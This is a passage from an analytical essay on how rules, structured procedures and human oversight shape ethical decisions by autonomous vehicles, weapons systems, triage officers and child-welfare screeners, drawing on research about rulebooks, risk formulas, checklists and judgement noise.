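A commander's intentions also matter, because a robot follows whatever constraints are active, while some soldiers refuse an order to kill civilians. In Arkin's design an operator can switch constraints on and off, but two people must approve any change to those drawn from the laws of war. Requiring two people is a sensible safeguard against one rogue officer, but not against a government that wants the constraints removed. Arkin notes that the robot would act only in support of an assigned mission, so a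 person is still involved at the highest level.

The governor seems never to have been used outside the laboratory. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had submitted the project and received little or no feedback, although the Defense Department kept talking to him. Simpler checks of the same type are now common. Military planners use no-strike lists, and some coding agents check each command against a user's list of forbidden commands before running it. These lists prohibit actions but rarely require any, and someone else still has to weigh the harms.

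### Putting rules in order

A drone can always decline to fire, but a car travelling at 50 km/h has no such option, and braking, swerving and carrying on may all break some rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a method that always picks the least bad option. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues designed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

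A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule assigns an outcome a number for how badly the outcome violates it, and zero means full compliance. A rule about speed might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, and a rule about harm might measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. When every rule has its own place in the ranking, the car compares its options on the top rule and uses the next one only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order.

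Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that can't stop in time, on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The car's rulebook has two rules. The higher-priority rule is to minimise the energy transferred to people, and the lower-priority rule is to minimise the time spent over the line. If the car brakes in its lane, it spends no time over the line but hits the cyclist and throws her forward at 5 metres per second. If she weighs 80 kg, that transfers 1,000 joules to her. A narrow swerve avoids her and puts the car over the line for two seconds. A wide swerve also avoids her but takes four seconds. Both swerves transfer no energy to her, so they rank above braking however long they take. The car makes the narrow swerve because it spends less time over the line.

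Now suppose the company adds a rule about leaving enough space around a person, without ranking it against the rule about the line. The wide swerve does better on space and the narrow one on the line, so neither counts as better overall. The operator with one rule against blocking fire exits and another against blocking ramps had the same problem. Engineers can find such gaps before the car is on the road and ask someone to set the missing priority. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a missing priority never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. The same is true of adding a new rule, provided it ranks below all the others.

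A strict ranking of rules would stop a car from ever driving if the top rule were to minimise risk, rather than to avoid certain harm. Every drive creates a small risk to somebody, and even the smallest reduction in that risk would outrank every reason to travel. Whoever writes the rules has to prevent this, for example by counting risks below some threshold as zero. But choosing the threshold means deciding how much danger a journey is worth, which the ranking was supposed to avoid.

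Interests other than safety can enter the ranking too. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues fed the planning software false data in which two vehicles, one in each lane, suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car moving at 9.5 metres per second. A collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When collisions that would be the car's fault ranked higher than those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. That ranking has some merit, because it can keep the car from steering into a driver who has done nothing wrong. But a company might prefer the same ranking to avoid being sued, and a reader couldn't tell from the rulebook which reason was behind it.

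According to Censi and colleagues, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. In 2020, nuTonomy's work passed to a joint venture between Aptiv and Hyundai, now called Motional, which has since turned towards driving models learned from data. A rulebook could still screen the routes such a model produces, but it would no longer explain why the model produced them.

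### Sharing risk among road users

Crashes like these are rare, but a car constantly distributes small risks among road users. For example, moving away from a cyclist on the right brings it closer to the traffic on the left. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a method for making these choices deliberately.

Their software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software uses the highest value reached along the path. The estimate of harm uses factors such as mass, speed and angle of impact, but ignores age and gender. The software rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. For each remaining path, it adds up penalties for risk, discomfort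 and slow progress, and it picks the path with the lowest total. If no path is acceptable, it picks the one with the lowest risk penalty. It then repeats the process for the next moment.

The risk cost has four parts:

Risk cost = *b* × average risk + *e* × inequality + *m* × worst harm − *b* × responsibility discount

The letters *b*, *e* and *m* are weights that somebody has to choose. Average risk is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users. Inequality is the average difference in risk across all pairs of road users. Worst harm is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 so that remote possibilities don't outweigh the other terms. The responsibility discount multiplies each person's risk by a number from 0 to just under 1, according to how responsible that person is for the danger, and adds up the results.

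For example, a car about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches can pass close to the cyclist, or slow down slightly and pass wide, nearer to the oncoming car. The figures below are invented. All the weights are 1, γ is 10, nobody is responsible for the danger, and the greatest possible harm is 0.5 for the close pass and 0.3 for the wide one.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
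| Risk to the passenger | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Average risk | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Inequality | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Worst harm | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Risk cost | 0.011 | 0.007 |

The car passes wide, although this raises the average risk by a quarter. A planner that minimised only average risk would have passed close and left the cyclist with most of the risk. Menon and Alexander argue that engineers must explicitly justify any transfer of risk from some people to others, even if the total falls. Here the total rises, and the justification has to be that the cyclist would otherwise bear far more than her share.

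Outsiders can find mistakes in a written formula that would be much harder to detect in a human driver, and this formula appears to contain one. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the software will never raise the risk of a responsible road user without any benefit. But the formula, as printed, divides the average risk by the number of road users and doesn't divide the discount. With three people on the road, anyone whose responsibility is above one third gets a discount larger than their share of the average. If the cyclist had broken a traffic rule and her responsibility were 0.9, the close pass would score 0.0020 and the wide pass 0.0043, and the car would choose the lower score and pass close to her. If the discount were also divided by three, the car would choose the wide pass.

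The researchers tested the method in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility term, because the simulated traffic couldn't react to the car. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the risks to the car's occupants rose by a smaller amount. The evidence from simulated crashes was weaker, because some of the people outside the car suffered similar harm under both planners. The researchers attributed this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They didn't compare the planner with human drivers.

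The idea was still at the research stage in early 2026. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes risk in motion planning as potential harm to the automated vehicle, and finds that existing work doesn't account for different road users' perspectives on risk. It proposes a planner that can switch between these perspectives. It acknowledges that driving ethics is hard to define objectively, and therefore hard to measure.

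### Germany's rules for driverless cars

Governments have adopted some rules of this kind. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Under these rules, authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. In an unavoidable accident, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people, and it must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

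The commission knew that some of these rules would occasionally lead to bad outcomes. A car that put people before property might hit a road tanker to avoid a minor injury and cause an oil spill, or do other damage that cut off a city's electricity. The commission adopted that rule anyway because it judged it technically feasible and thought it had the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases. This is a fair defence of an imperfect rule, because the alternative was a car that could predict every consequence of a crash, which nobody could build.

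The commission was more cautious about numbers of victims. It held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several others. Yet it thought a general policy of programming cars to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable if this lowered the risk to every road user equally, and compared this to vaccination. Nobody knows before an accident who the victims will be, so everyone has reason to agree to the policy. The commission couldn't reach full agreement about cases where several people are already in imminent danger and a car could save more of them by steering one way than the other.

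It also decided that some choices shouldn't have a rule. It said that a decision between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, and that programmers can't standardise it in a way that is beyond ethical question. This is close to the argument for case-by-case judgement, but a driverless car has no driver to make that judgement, and a remote agent would be far too slow. If programmers choose not to write a rule for the case, the car will still act on rules they wrote for other purposes, such as braking hard and staying in lane.

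In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Some of them became law four years later. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) explains that a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering someone's life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The Act also keeps people involved by requiring a human supervisor who can switch off the automated driving and approve certain manoeuvres.

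Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom sat on the commission, criticise the Act for leaving "personal characteristics" undefined. The Act doesn't settle whether a car may treat a pedestrian who is crossing illegally differently from one who isn't. Geisslinger's responsibility discount does treat them differently, so an engineer who sets the discount is answering a question that parliament left open.

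### Who writes the rules

Censi and colleagues, engineers at nuTonomy, thought that national or global regulations, made after informed public debate, should fix the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability, rather than engineers. Geisslinger and colleagues left their weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a social consensus among all road users. Companies that set their own rules have reason to put passengers first, since passengers pay and prefer cars that protect them above all else. Members of public committees have interests too. The German commission included a member of Daimler's management board and Volkswagen's head of research and development, alongside a bishop, several law professors and the head of a consumer federation.

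*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method from safety engineering in which a developer must set out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable. Under the paper's test, using a system is acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object. A robotaxi company, for example, would have to state who benefits, who bears the remaining risk, and whether the distribution is fair. The people affected would have a formal role in writing and checking the argument. This process makes the argument's assumptions easier to see. It doesn't produce an answer mechanically, and its designers intend it to support human judgement.

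People who write a rule in advance have advantages over an operator. They can take months, consult people who disagree with them, test drafts, and correct the rule when it turns out badly. But they have to imagine the situation, while the operator can see it, and rules have failed in use in situations nobody had imagined. Surveys of the public may not settle what a rule should say, because people's answers to moral dilemmas can change from one occasion to the next.

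A rule's mistakes are also distributed differently among people. Suppose operators get 2% of 10,000 decisions wrong, more or less at random. Their 200 mistakes affect all sorts of people. A rule that is wrong only in the 2% of cases involving wheelchair users also makes 200 mistakes, but all of them affect wheelchair users. This pattern is easier to notice than random mistakes. It is also easier to fix, because one correction to the software reaches every vehicle, but the rule keeps harming wheelchair users until someone makes that correction.

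Writing a rule doesn't remove all the noise in human judgement either. If the minister had appointed 14 other people, they might have written different rules, and cars all over Germany would have followed those instead. We can see whether operators disagree by giving two of them the same case, but we usually can't compare committees this way because only one sits. A government could test for disagreement by giving two committees the same brief, keeping them apart, and comparing the weights and priorities they chose.

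## The case for structuring human judgement

Comparing separate judgements could help with individual decisions as well as with rules. Supporters of the middle view would still have a person decide about the strike, the family or the robot. But they think even a capable person judges more reliably when somebody has settled beforehand what to assess, in what order, and what happens if two reviewers disagree.

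### Scoring before deciding

The best-known method of this kind, the mediating assessments protocol, comes from business. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) begins with the job interview. An interviewer forms an impression within minutes, asks questions that tend to confirm it, and revises it slowly. The impression is simpler than the person, and it can rest on things that shouldn't count, such as a man's height or deep voice. Similarly, a child-welfare screener who reads about an old arrest on the first page of a file may see an ambiguous remark on page nine as a sign of danger.

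Under the protocol, the decision-makers choose a handful of factors that matter before they look at the case. They then score each factor using only the evidence on that factor, without influencing one another. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the scores are in. The exception is a fact that settles the matter by itself, such as accounting fraud at a company the board wants to buy.

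Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the factors fixed weights, partly because executives reject formulas that leave no room for intuition and partly because factors can interact. If one factor matters far more than the others, they suggest assessing it first and treating it as make-or-break. For repeated decisions, they recommend expressing ratings as percentiles. One reader may take "strong evidence" as praise and another as polite doubt, but "stronger than in 80% of last year's files" is harder to misread.

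In a hypothetical example, someone alleges that a mother leaves her eight-year-old daughter alone overnight. Two screeners, Maya and Tom, each score five factors from 0 to 100 without conferring. Higher scores favour sending an investigator.

| | Maya | Tom | Maya, after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the alleged harm | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Strength of the evidence | 40 | 80 | 75 |
| How soon harm could happen | 60 | 60 | 60 |
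| Lack of another protective adult | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| How little a visit would hurt the family | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 59 | 57 |

Left to themselves, Maya would have closed the case and Tom would have sent someone, and their supervisor would have seen only a "no" and a "yes". Their scores are within five points of each other on four factors and 40 points apart on the evidence. Tom has found a note from the school nurse, filed under the girl's previous surname. Maya reads it and raises her evidence score to 75. Each then privately writes down an overall decision, and both choose to investigate. They don't have to follow the averages, since a very high score for seriousness could justify a visit even if the average were low.

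Maya might also have read the note, raised her score, and still opposed the visit because she cares more than Tom does about the fear it would cause. They would then agree on the facts but disagree about moral weighing, and no further document would resolve that. Somebody with authority would have to decide, and if the same disagreement kept coming up, the agency would know it needed a policy. Revealing these moral disagreements may be the most useful thing the protocol does for ethical decisions.

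The protocol works less well when both people have read the whole file, since the arrest on page one can influence all five scores. An agency could give the evidence to one person and the family's circumstances to another, but this takes more staff, and somebody still has to consider the family as a whole. The protocol also takes time, and a Waymo agent who answers within seconds can't score five factors and then reflect on them.

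There is little evidence about the protocol itself. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted it told Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony that it saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. The three researchers expected that measuring its effects would take years.

### Procedures for doubt and disagreement

When there is no time for scoring, an organisation can still set some of the steps in advance. The simplest is to add a second review by someone who doesn't know what the first reviewer decided. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions get through.

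But reviewers who look at the same file often make the same mistake. Suppose the file would fool anyone in 5% of harmful cases, and that the reviewers' other mistakes are independent. If each reviewer still approves 10% of harmful actions, two together approve about 5.3%, more than five times the 1% they would approve if all their mistakes were independent. Adding a third or fourth reviewer could never bring the figure below 5%. The soldiers around Ray Ramos in Afghanistan were in this position, because every source they consulted agreed and was wrong. A second reviewer therefore helps most when she has a different source of information, such as a phone call to the shop behind the fire exit.

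Old information is one common cause of shared mistakes. To address this, an organisation can give each fact an expiry date, after which the software blocks approval until somebody checks the fact again. The right interval depends on how quickly the fact can change. A record of a building's use might stay valid for a few months, but a count of the people inside might last only minutes. A sensible expiry date might have prompted someone to look again at the building in Minab. If the intervals are too short, though, staff who have to reconfirm hundreds of facts a day will start confirming them without looking.

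Organisations also need to decide what happens when reviewers disagree. Stopping by default catches more harmful actions, but it also blocks more harmless ones. If each of two reviewers independently objects to 10% of harmless actions, at least one of them will object to 19%. That may be acceptable for a military strike that can wait, but not for a robotaxi that would stop in front of an ambulance. For the girl left alone at night, "stopping" isn't well defined, because doing nothing is also a decision about her safety. The default should be whichever option is easier to correct if it turns out to be wrong, and this will differ between settings.

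Hospitals have used another kind of procedure, which separates the person who decides from the person with a stake in the answer. In *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Douglas White and Bernard Lo proposed that a triage officer, rather than the treating doctors, should allocate scarce ventilators. A doctor owes loyalty to her own patient and can hardly compare that patient fairly with a stranger. The separation also spares her from refusing treatment to someone in her care. In targeting, the equivalent would be to keep the officer who proposes a strike from approving it. The drawback is that a triage officer knows the patients mainly through their records, which is what people who argue for individual justice object to.

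Machines can also narrow a person's choice. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The machine acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person picks if there are several. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any answer, but in the delivery-drone experiment, cutting six options to two made no detectable difference. The guarantee also depends on past cases with known right answers, which exist for identifying an object in a photograph but not for deciding whose safety should come first.

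### Estimating civilian harm before a strike

Armed forces have combined many of these steps in a method for estimating collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians, their property or the environment from an attack on a lawful target. The European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016) describes the version for EU-led operations, which draws on NATO's. Every pre-planned attack with explosive force must go through it.

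Staff normally have to identify the target by at least two different means before the estimate begins. The method has five levels. At the first, planners check whether the attack could affect anything civilian in the area. If it couldn't, and no special hazard such as a chemical release is likely, the commander with authority at that level may approve the attack. If the target fails the test, nobody may attack it until planners have examined it more closely at a higher level, where they consider changes to the weapon or how it is used that would reduce the danger. At the fifth level, no such changes remain, so planners accept that some harm looks unavoidable and estimate the casualties.

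The operation's plan states who may approve an attack at each level. If the expected harm exceeds what a commander may accept, he must ask the next level of command. The decision can go as high as the Political and Security Committee, made up of ambassadors from the member states. A national officer known as the red card holder can at any point stop his country's forces from taking part.

The method specifies what people must examine and who must agree, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the commander. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no level of the method has a formula for "excessive". Arkin's governor used a table for this comparison, whereas here the commander has to make it with an estimate of only one side.

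The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction that has since been replaced, describes collateral damage estimates as "perishable" and warns commanders not to treat them as "ground truth". Analysts had to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any step they took to reduce the expected harm. The estimates couldn't account for weapons that malfunctioned, or for people walking or driving past. Commanders could also decide that other considerations, such as the risk to their own troops, outweighed the estimate.

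The American instruction also has a useful rule for doubtful cases. A command could add a place to its no-strike list before anyone had verified what it was, which protected it while staff checked. Whenever the list changed, the command had to compare it with its target lists. But a 2015 revision made clear that someone other than the analyst was mainly responsible for identifying the target. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means an analyst can very carefully estimate the danger to the neighbours of a building that everyone has misidentified.

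A shared method can also spread errors, because if its tables underestimate the casualties from some kind of attack, every analyst who uses them correctly will too. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the American method against the actual results of strikes, which could correct underestimates and relieve commanders of unfounded worries where the tables overestimate casualties. Neither the European nor the American document gives figures on how many lives the method has saved. Armed forces have used it for years and through several wars, which shows that they can work with it, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison of estimated and actual deaths would be.

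American commanders also needed higher approval for any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. The Pentagon dropped this cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number there is no "forcing mechanism" to make officials discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. But commanders may come to treat the number as an allowance and look less hard at any strike below it.

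### Making institutions show that oversight works

Most laws on human oversight require much less structure than this. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an employee sign off on each decision. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

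Green reviews the research on how people work with algorithms and concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. The expectation also seems odd. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than its staff, then relies on the same staff to notice when the system is wrong. Green suspects that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Green also complains that the policies make bad systems easier to adopt. Officials who would never let a flawed algorithm decide alone feel safe using it once a person is involved, and that person gets the blame when things go wrong. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had also said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the responsibility lay mainly with the people who chose to buy and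 use such a system.

Courts have relied on the same reassurance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is only useful if it changes some sentences, and the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify those changes.

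He proposes that an agency should have to justify a system before using it. It would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, because some uses, such as police facial recognition in his view, would be unjust even if the software were accurate. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless experiments showed that adding the algorithm helped.

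The experiments would begin with members of the public in a laboratory, because such studies are quick and harmless, and then move to the professionals who would use the system. The agency would have to show that people can perform the planned oversight and that decisions improve. It would also have to keep monitoring after launch, for example by checking whether staff overrule the algorithm more often for one racial group. An elected body or the public would then review the agency's report and could reject the system. Green models this review on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

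The proposal's strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the institution. At present, an agency can assume that oversight works until a scandal shows otherwise. But the proposal fits some settings badly. An army can't publish the details of its targeting software for comment, and a robotaxi company may update its software many times in the months that a review would take. Showing that decisions "improve" also requires a measure of a good decision. Green mentions accurate predictions and fairness, which would be adequate for assessing a bail score but not for judging whether an officer had been right to risk a taxi driver's life to destroy a convoy.

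Green's default also has a drawback. If an agency can't prove that its staff work well with an algorithm, the staff go back to deciding alone, and nobody has to prove that they decide well. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its decisions in other ways. One way is to structure them. He thinks some of the methods in use or under study are promising enough to test, including asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice and requiring a written reason for every override.

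### What structure does for predictions

The strongest evidence for structure comes from studies of prediction, where researchers can later check who was right. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' own judgement with a fixed formula or rule, on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

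In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found a larger gap in hiring. When experts combined test scores, interviews and other information in their heads, their ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance. When a formula combined the information, the correlation was 0.44. If ratings and performance both follow bell curves, an expert picking the better of two candidates would be right about 59% of the time, and the formula about 65%.

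These results fit the middle view poorly, because they support removing the person from the final step. Evidence on interviews fits it better, since a person still does the judging. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. Michael McDaniel and colleagues estimated in 1994 that interview ratings had a correlation with job performance of 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones. Paul Sackett and colleagues recalculated older results in 2022 with more cautious statistical corrections and got 0.42 and 0.19. On their figures, a structured interview would identify the better of two candidates about 64% of the time and an unstructured one 56%, compared with 50% by chance.

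Kahneman's experience suggests that intuition is useful once the scoring is over. In 1956 he redesigned the interviews that the Israeli army used to assess recruits. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted performance poorly. He had them score six traits separately instead, including punctuality, sociability and what the army then called "masculine pride". The plain average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating made after the scoring was also useful, and Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony report that combining it with the average gave the best predictions. The list of traits also shows that a structured method is limited by someone's judgement of what matters.

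How much of this applies to ethical decisions depends on why structure works. Part of the benefit comes from fitting a formula to outcomes, which doesn't help with moral weighing because no outcome shows whether a child's safety was worth a family's distress. Another part comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that a simple formula fitted to a clinician's own past judgements usually predicted better than the clinician did. The formula used no information the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, while the clinician's judgement varied from day to day. Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that formulas which gave every factor equal weight also tended to predict better than experts. An operator with sound values who applies them unevenly might benefit in the same way, but one with bad values would become more consistently wrong.

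Many ethical decisions also include predictions, such as whether a strike will kill people in the next building or whether a child will come to harm. These are factual questions, even though the decisions about them aren't, and existing evidence indicates that structure can improve how people answer them. However, structured interviews change what the interviewer finds out as well as how she judges it. Operators may lack the first advantage, because a reviewer with a fixed file can't ask questions to learn more.

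### What it does for ethical decisions

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports the most direct test of how structure affects moral judgements, an online experiment with 1,313 people. Participants rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The two cases in each pair were morally equivalent, so a consistent person should have rated them the same. In the first round, participants gave the two cases different ratings 62% of the time, although the gap averaged only about one point per pair.

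Everyone then rated the cases again, in one of three ways. Some saw them one at a time, as before. Others saw the two cases of each pair side by side. A third group also saw them side by side, but first looked at their own earlier ratings and said whether these were consistent. The sum of each person's gaps fell by 23% on average for people who saw the cases one at a time, by 38% for those who only saw them side by side, and by 48% for those who first reviewed their earlier ratings.

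The improvement from seeing the cases together is fairly secure, but the extra improvement from the prompt isn't, because a difference that large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the prompt did nothing. The prompt's effect looks smaller still in other figures from the experiment. Based on each group's average score, the reductions were 42% without the prompt and 46% with it, and the two groups completely resolved almost the same share of their inconsistencies, 52% and 51%. Some people admitted that they had been inconsistent but changed nothing, and others became consistent without admitting anything.

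A company could use this cheaply by showing an operator the most similar past case next to the new one. But someone would have to choose that case, and deciding which cases are alike is often the moral question itself. Most software would treat an empty ramp the same whether or not a wheelchair user was just inside the door. People can also make two answers match by changing the better one, and the experiment would not have detected this because it measured only whether the answers agreed.

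In 2002, Debbie Travers and colleagues compared two triage systems in an American emergency department. The older one had nurses put patients into three broad categories, while the newer Emergency Severity Index had them answer a fixed series of questions that led to one of five. Agreement between nurses, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.53 with the older system to 0.68 with the newer one. The nurses were mostly judging medical urgency, so the result is better evidence about factual assessment than about moral weighing.

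Pandemic triage was closer to a pure ethical decision, because giving a ventilator to one patient could mean refusing another. Many American protocols ranked patients partly by a score called SOFA, which rates how badly six organ systems are failing. Robert Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested it on 675 patients on ventilators with COVID-19 pneumonia. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the one who died had the worse score only 59% of the time. Age alone did better, at 66%, but many people think it unfair to ration care by age. The same year, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found that the score overestimated deaths among Black patients, so hospitals that followed it exactly would have given some of those patients too low a priority.

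A triage officer who applied such a protocol consistently, with impartial intentions and no loyalty to any particular patient, would still have distributed ventilators badly because the criterion was flawed. Researchers could find the flaw because the protocol was written down, but they published their results a year into the pandemic.

Some people would rather train those who make ethical judgements than structure how they make them. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) describe a group exercise that draws on how early monastic communities made decisions together. Participants consider an AI system, write down the risks they see and choose the one they think most serious, then do the same for recommendations. They sit in a circle and read out what they have written, without comment, while everyone else takes notes. Each participant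 then picks a recommendation from someone else. In the full version, small groups then agree on a shortlist.

Thirteen employees of an Italian digital services company, 20 people at a research workshop and 15 university students tried the exercise. The employees spent four hours discussing an AI assistant their company was building. They rated the exercise 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection and 5 out of 5 for the usefulness of practising moral abilities in their work. The company used the results in developing the assistant. But the pilots had no comparison group, and nobody tested whether participants made better decisions afterwards. The pilots do show that people will take such an exercise seriously, which is useful for an organisation to know before paying for a proper trial.

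In any group procedure, a concern that only one person has noticed can disappear when the group counts up its priorities, even if reading rounds give everyone a hearing. One student said they would have put sustainability first on their own, but the group chose data privacy, which more members had mentioned. In the company, some participants also worried about speaking in front of more senior colleagues. Writing answers down first helps with both problems only if someone reads the unusual answers.

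### When a checklist becomes a formality

One worry about structuring judgement is that people will fill in the form and stop thinking. Hospitals have tested this on a large scale with surgical checklists. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on hospitals in eight cities around the world that had introduced a 19-item safety checklist, which has the team confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported outcomes at 101 of those hospitals before and after they adopted checklists. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported almost complete compliance.

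There are several possible explanations. Ontario's hospitals started with fewer deaths, so they had less to gain, and the earlier study had no control group. But the eight hospitals had volunteered, trained their teams and monitored the checklist's use, whereas staff in Ontario could satisfy the requirement by ticking the boxes. Managers who looked only at compliance would have thought the checklist was working perfectly.

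Scores can also become a formality when a screener decides within a minute that a family is dangerous and then chooses five numbers to match. The form makes her snap judgement look careful, so a judge or an inspector may trust it more than a plain opinion. An agency can check its records for screeners whose five scores nearly always rise and fall together. If her colleagues' scores don't do this, a screener is probably basing all five on her overall impression.

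Crafa and Scantamburlo make a deeper objection, arguing that people want human oversight because it brings in discretion, yet organisations design it as a procedure to execute, just as they design the algorithm it is supposed to check. Their own pilots hint that familiar categories can let people avoid thinking about the case in front of them. Participants at the research workshop, who knew the field, tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "human in the loop" and "checking for bias". The company employees, who would have to live with the system under discussion, wrote about how it might affect their work and each other.

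This is a good reason to keep lists short and leave room for reasons that aren't on them, but it doesn't show that people think harder without a list. An interviewer who trusts her first impression isn't exercising much discretion either. Organisations can test an item by checking whether it ever changes a decision. If reviewers have answered "yes" to the same question 5,000 times, the organisation should either drop the question or find out whether reviewers still read it.

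Hiding known mistakes among the real cases can show whether a reviewer is checking them. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the bag scans that screeners see. A reviewer who would normally catch half of such mistakes has about a one in a thousand chance of missing ten in a row. If she does miss ten, her tidy forms are not evidence that she was checking. The planted cases need to resemble real ones, and the software has to intercept her approval of a planted case before it takes effect. This method works better for mistakes of fact than for mistakes in weighing considerations, because whoever plants a case has to know the right answer.

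## How consistent moral judgements are

Researchers can't test how an operator weighs moral considerations by planting a known mistake among the cases if thoughtful people disagree about the right answer. They can still identify some mistakes, most easily breaches of norms that nearly everyone accepts. For example, a screener who sends an investigator because of a family's race has made a mistake, regardless of where the threshold for investigating should be. But such norms settle few of the cases that people find hard.

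People can also contradict themselves. If an officer approves a strike on Monday and rejects an identical one on Friday, with no new information or reasons, at least one of his answers is wrong, even if we don't know which. Repeating the question therefore gives a minimum error rate. An officer who approves the same strike eight times out of ten has made at least two mistakes, and eight if he should have rejected it. The test doesn't detect mistakes that someone makes every time. It can also be unfair to someone who changed her mind after thinking harder, so researchers have to ask why answers change.

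Another sign of error is that a judgement changes with something irrelevant, such as the order in which cases arrive. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research posted on an online forum, acknowledges that calling a factor irrelevant is itself a moral claim. But under almost every moral theory, a child's safety should not depend on whose file the screener read before hers.

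Disagreement between two people is weaker evidence of a mistake, because some cases may have several acceptable answers. If a case has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Either way, the disagreement is a problem for a family whose outcome depends on which screener is on shift.

### Measuring noise

The formula used earlier for judges' risk estimates also applies to reviewers' scores:

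Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

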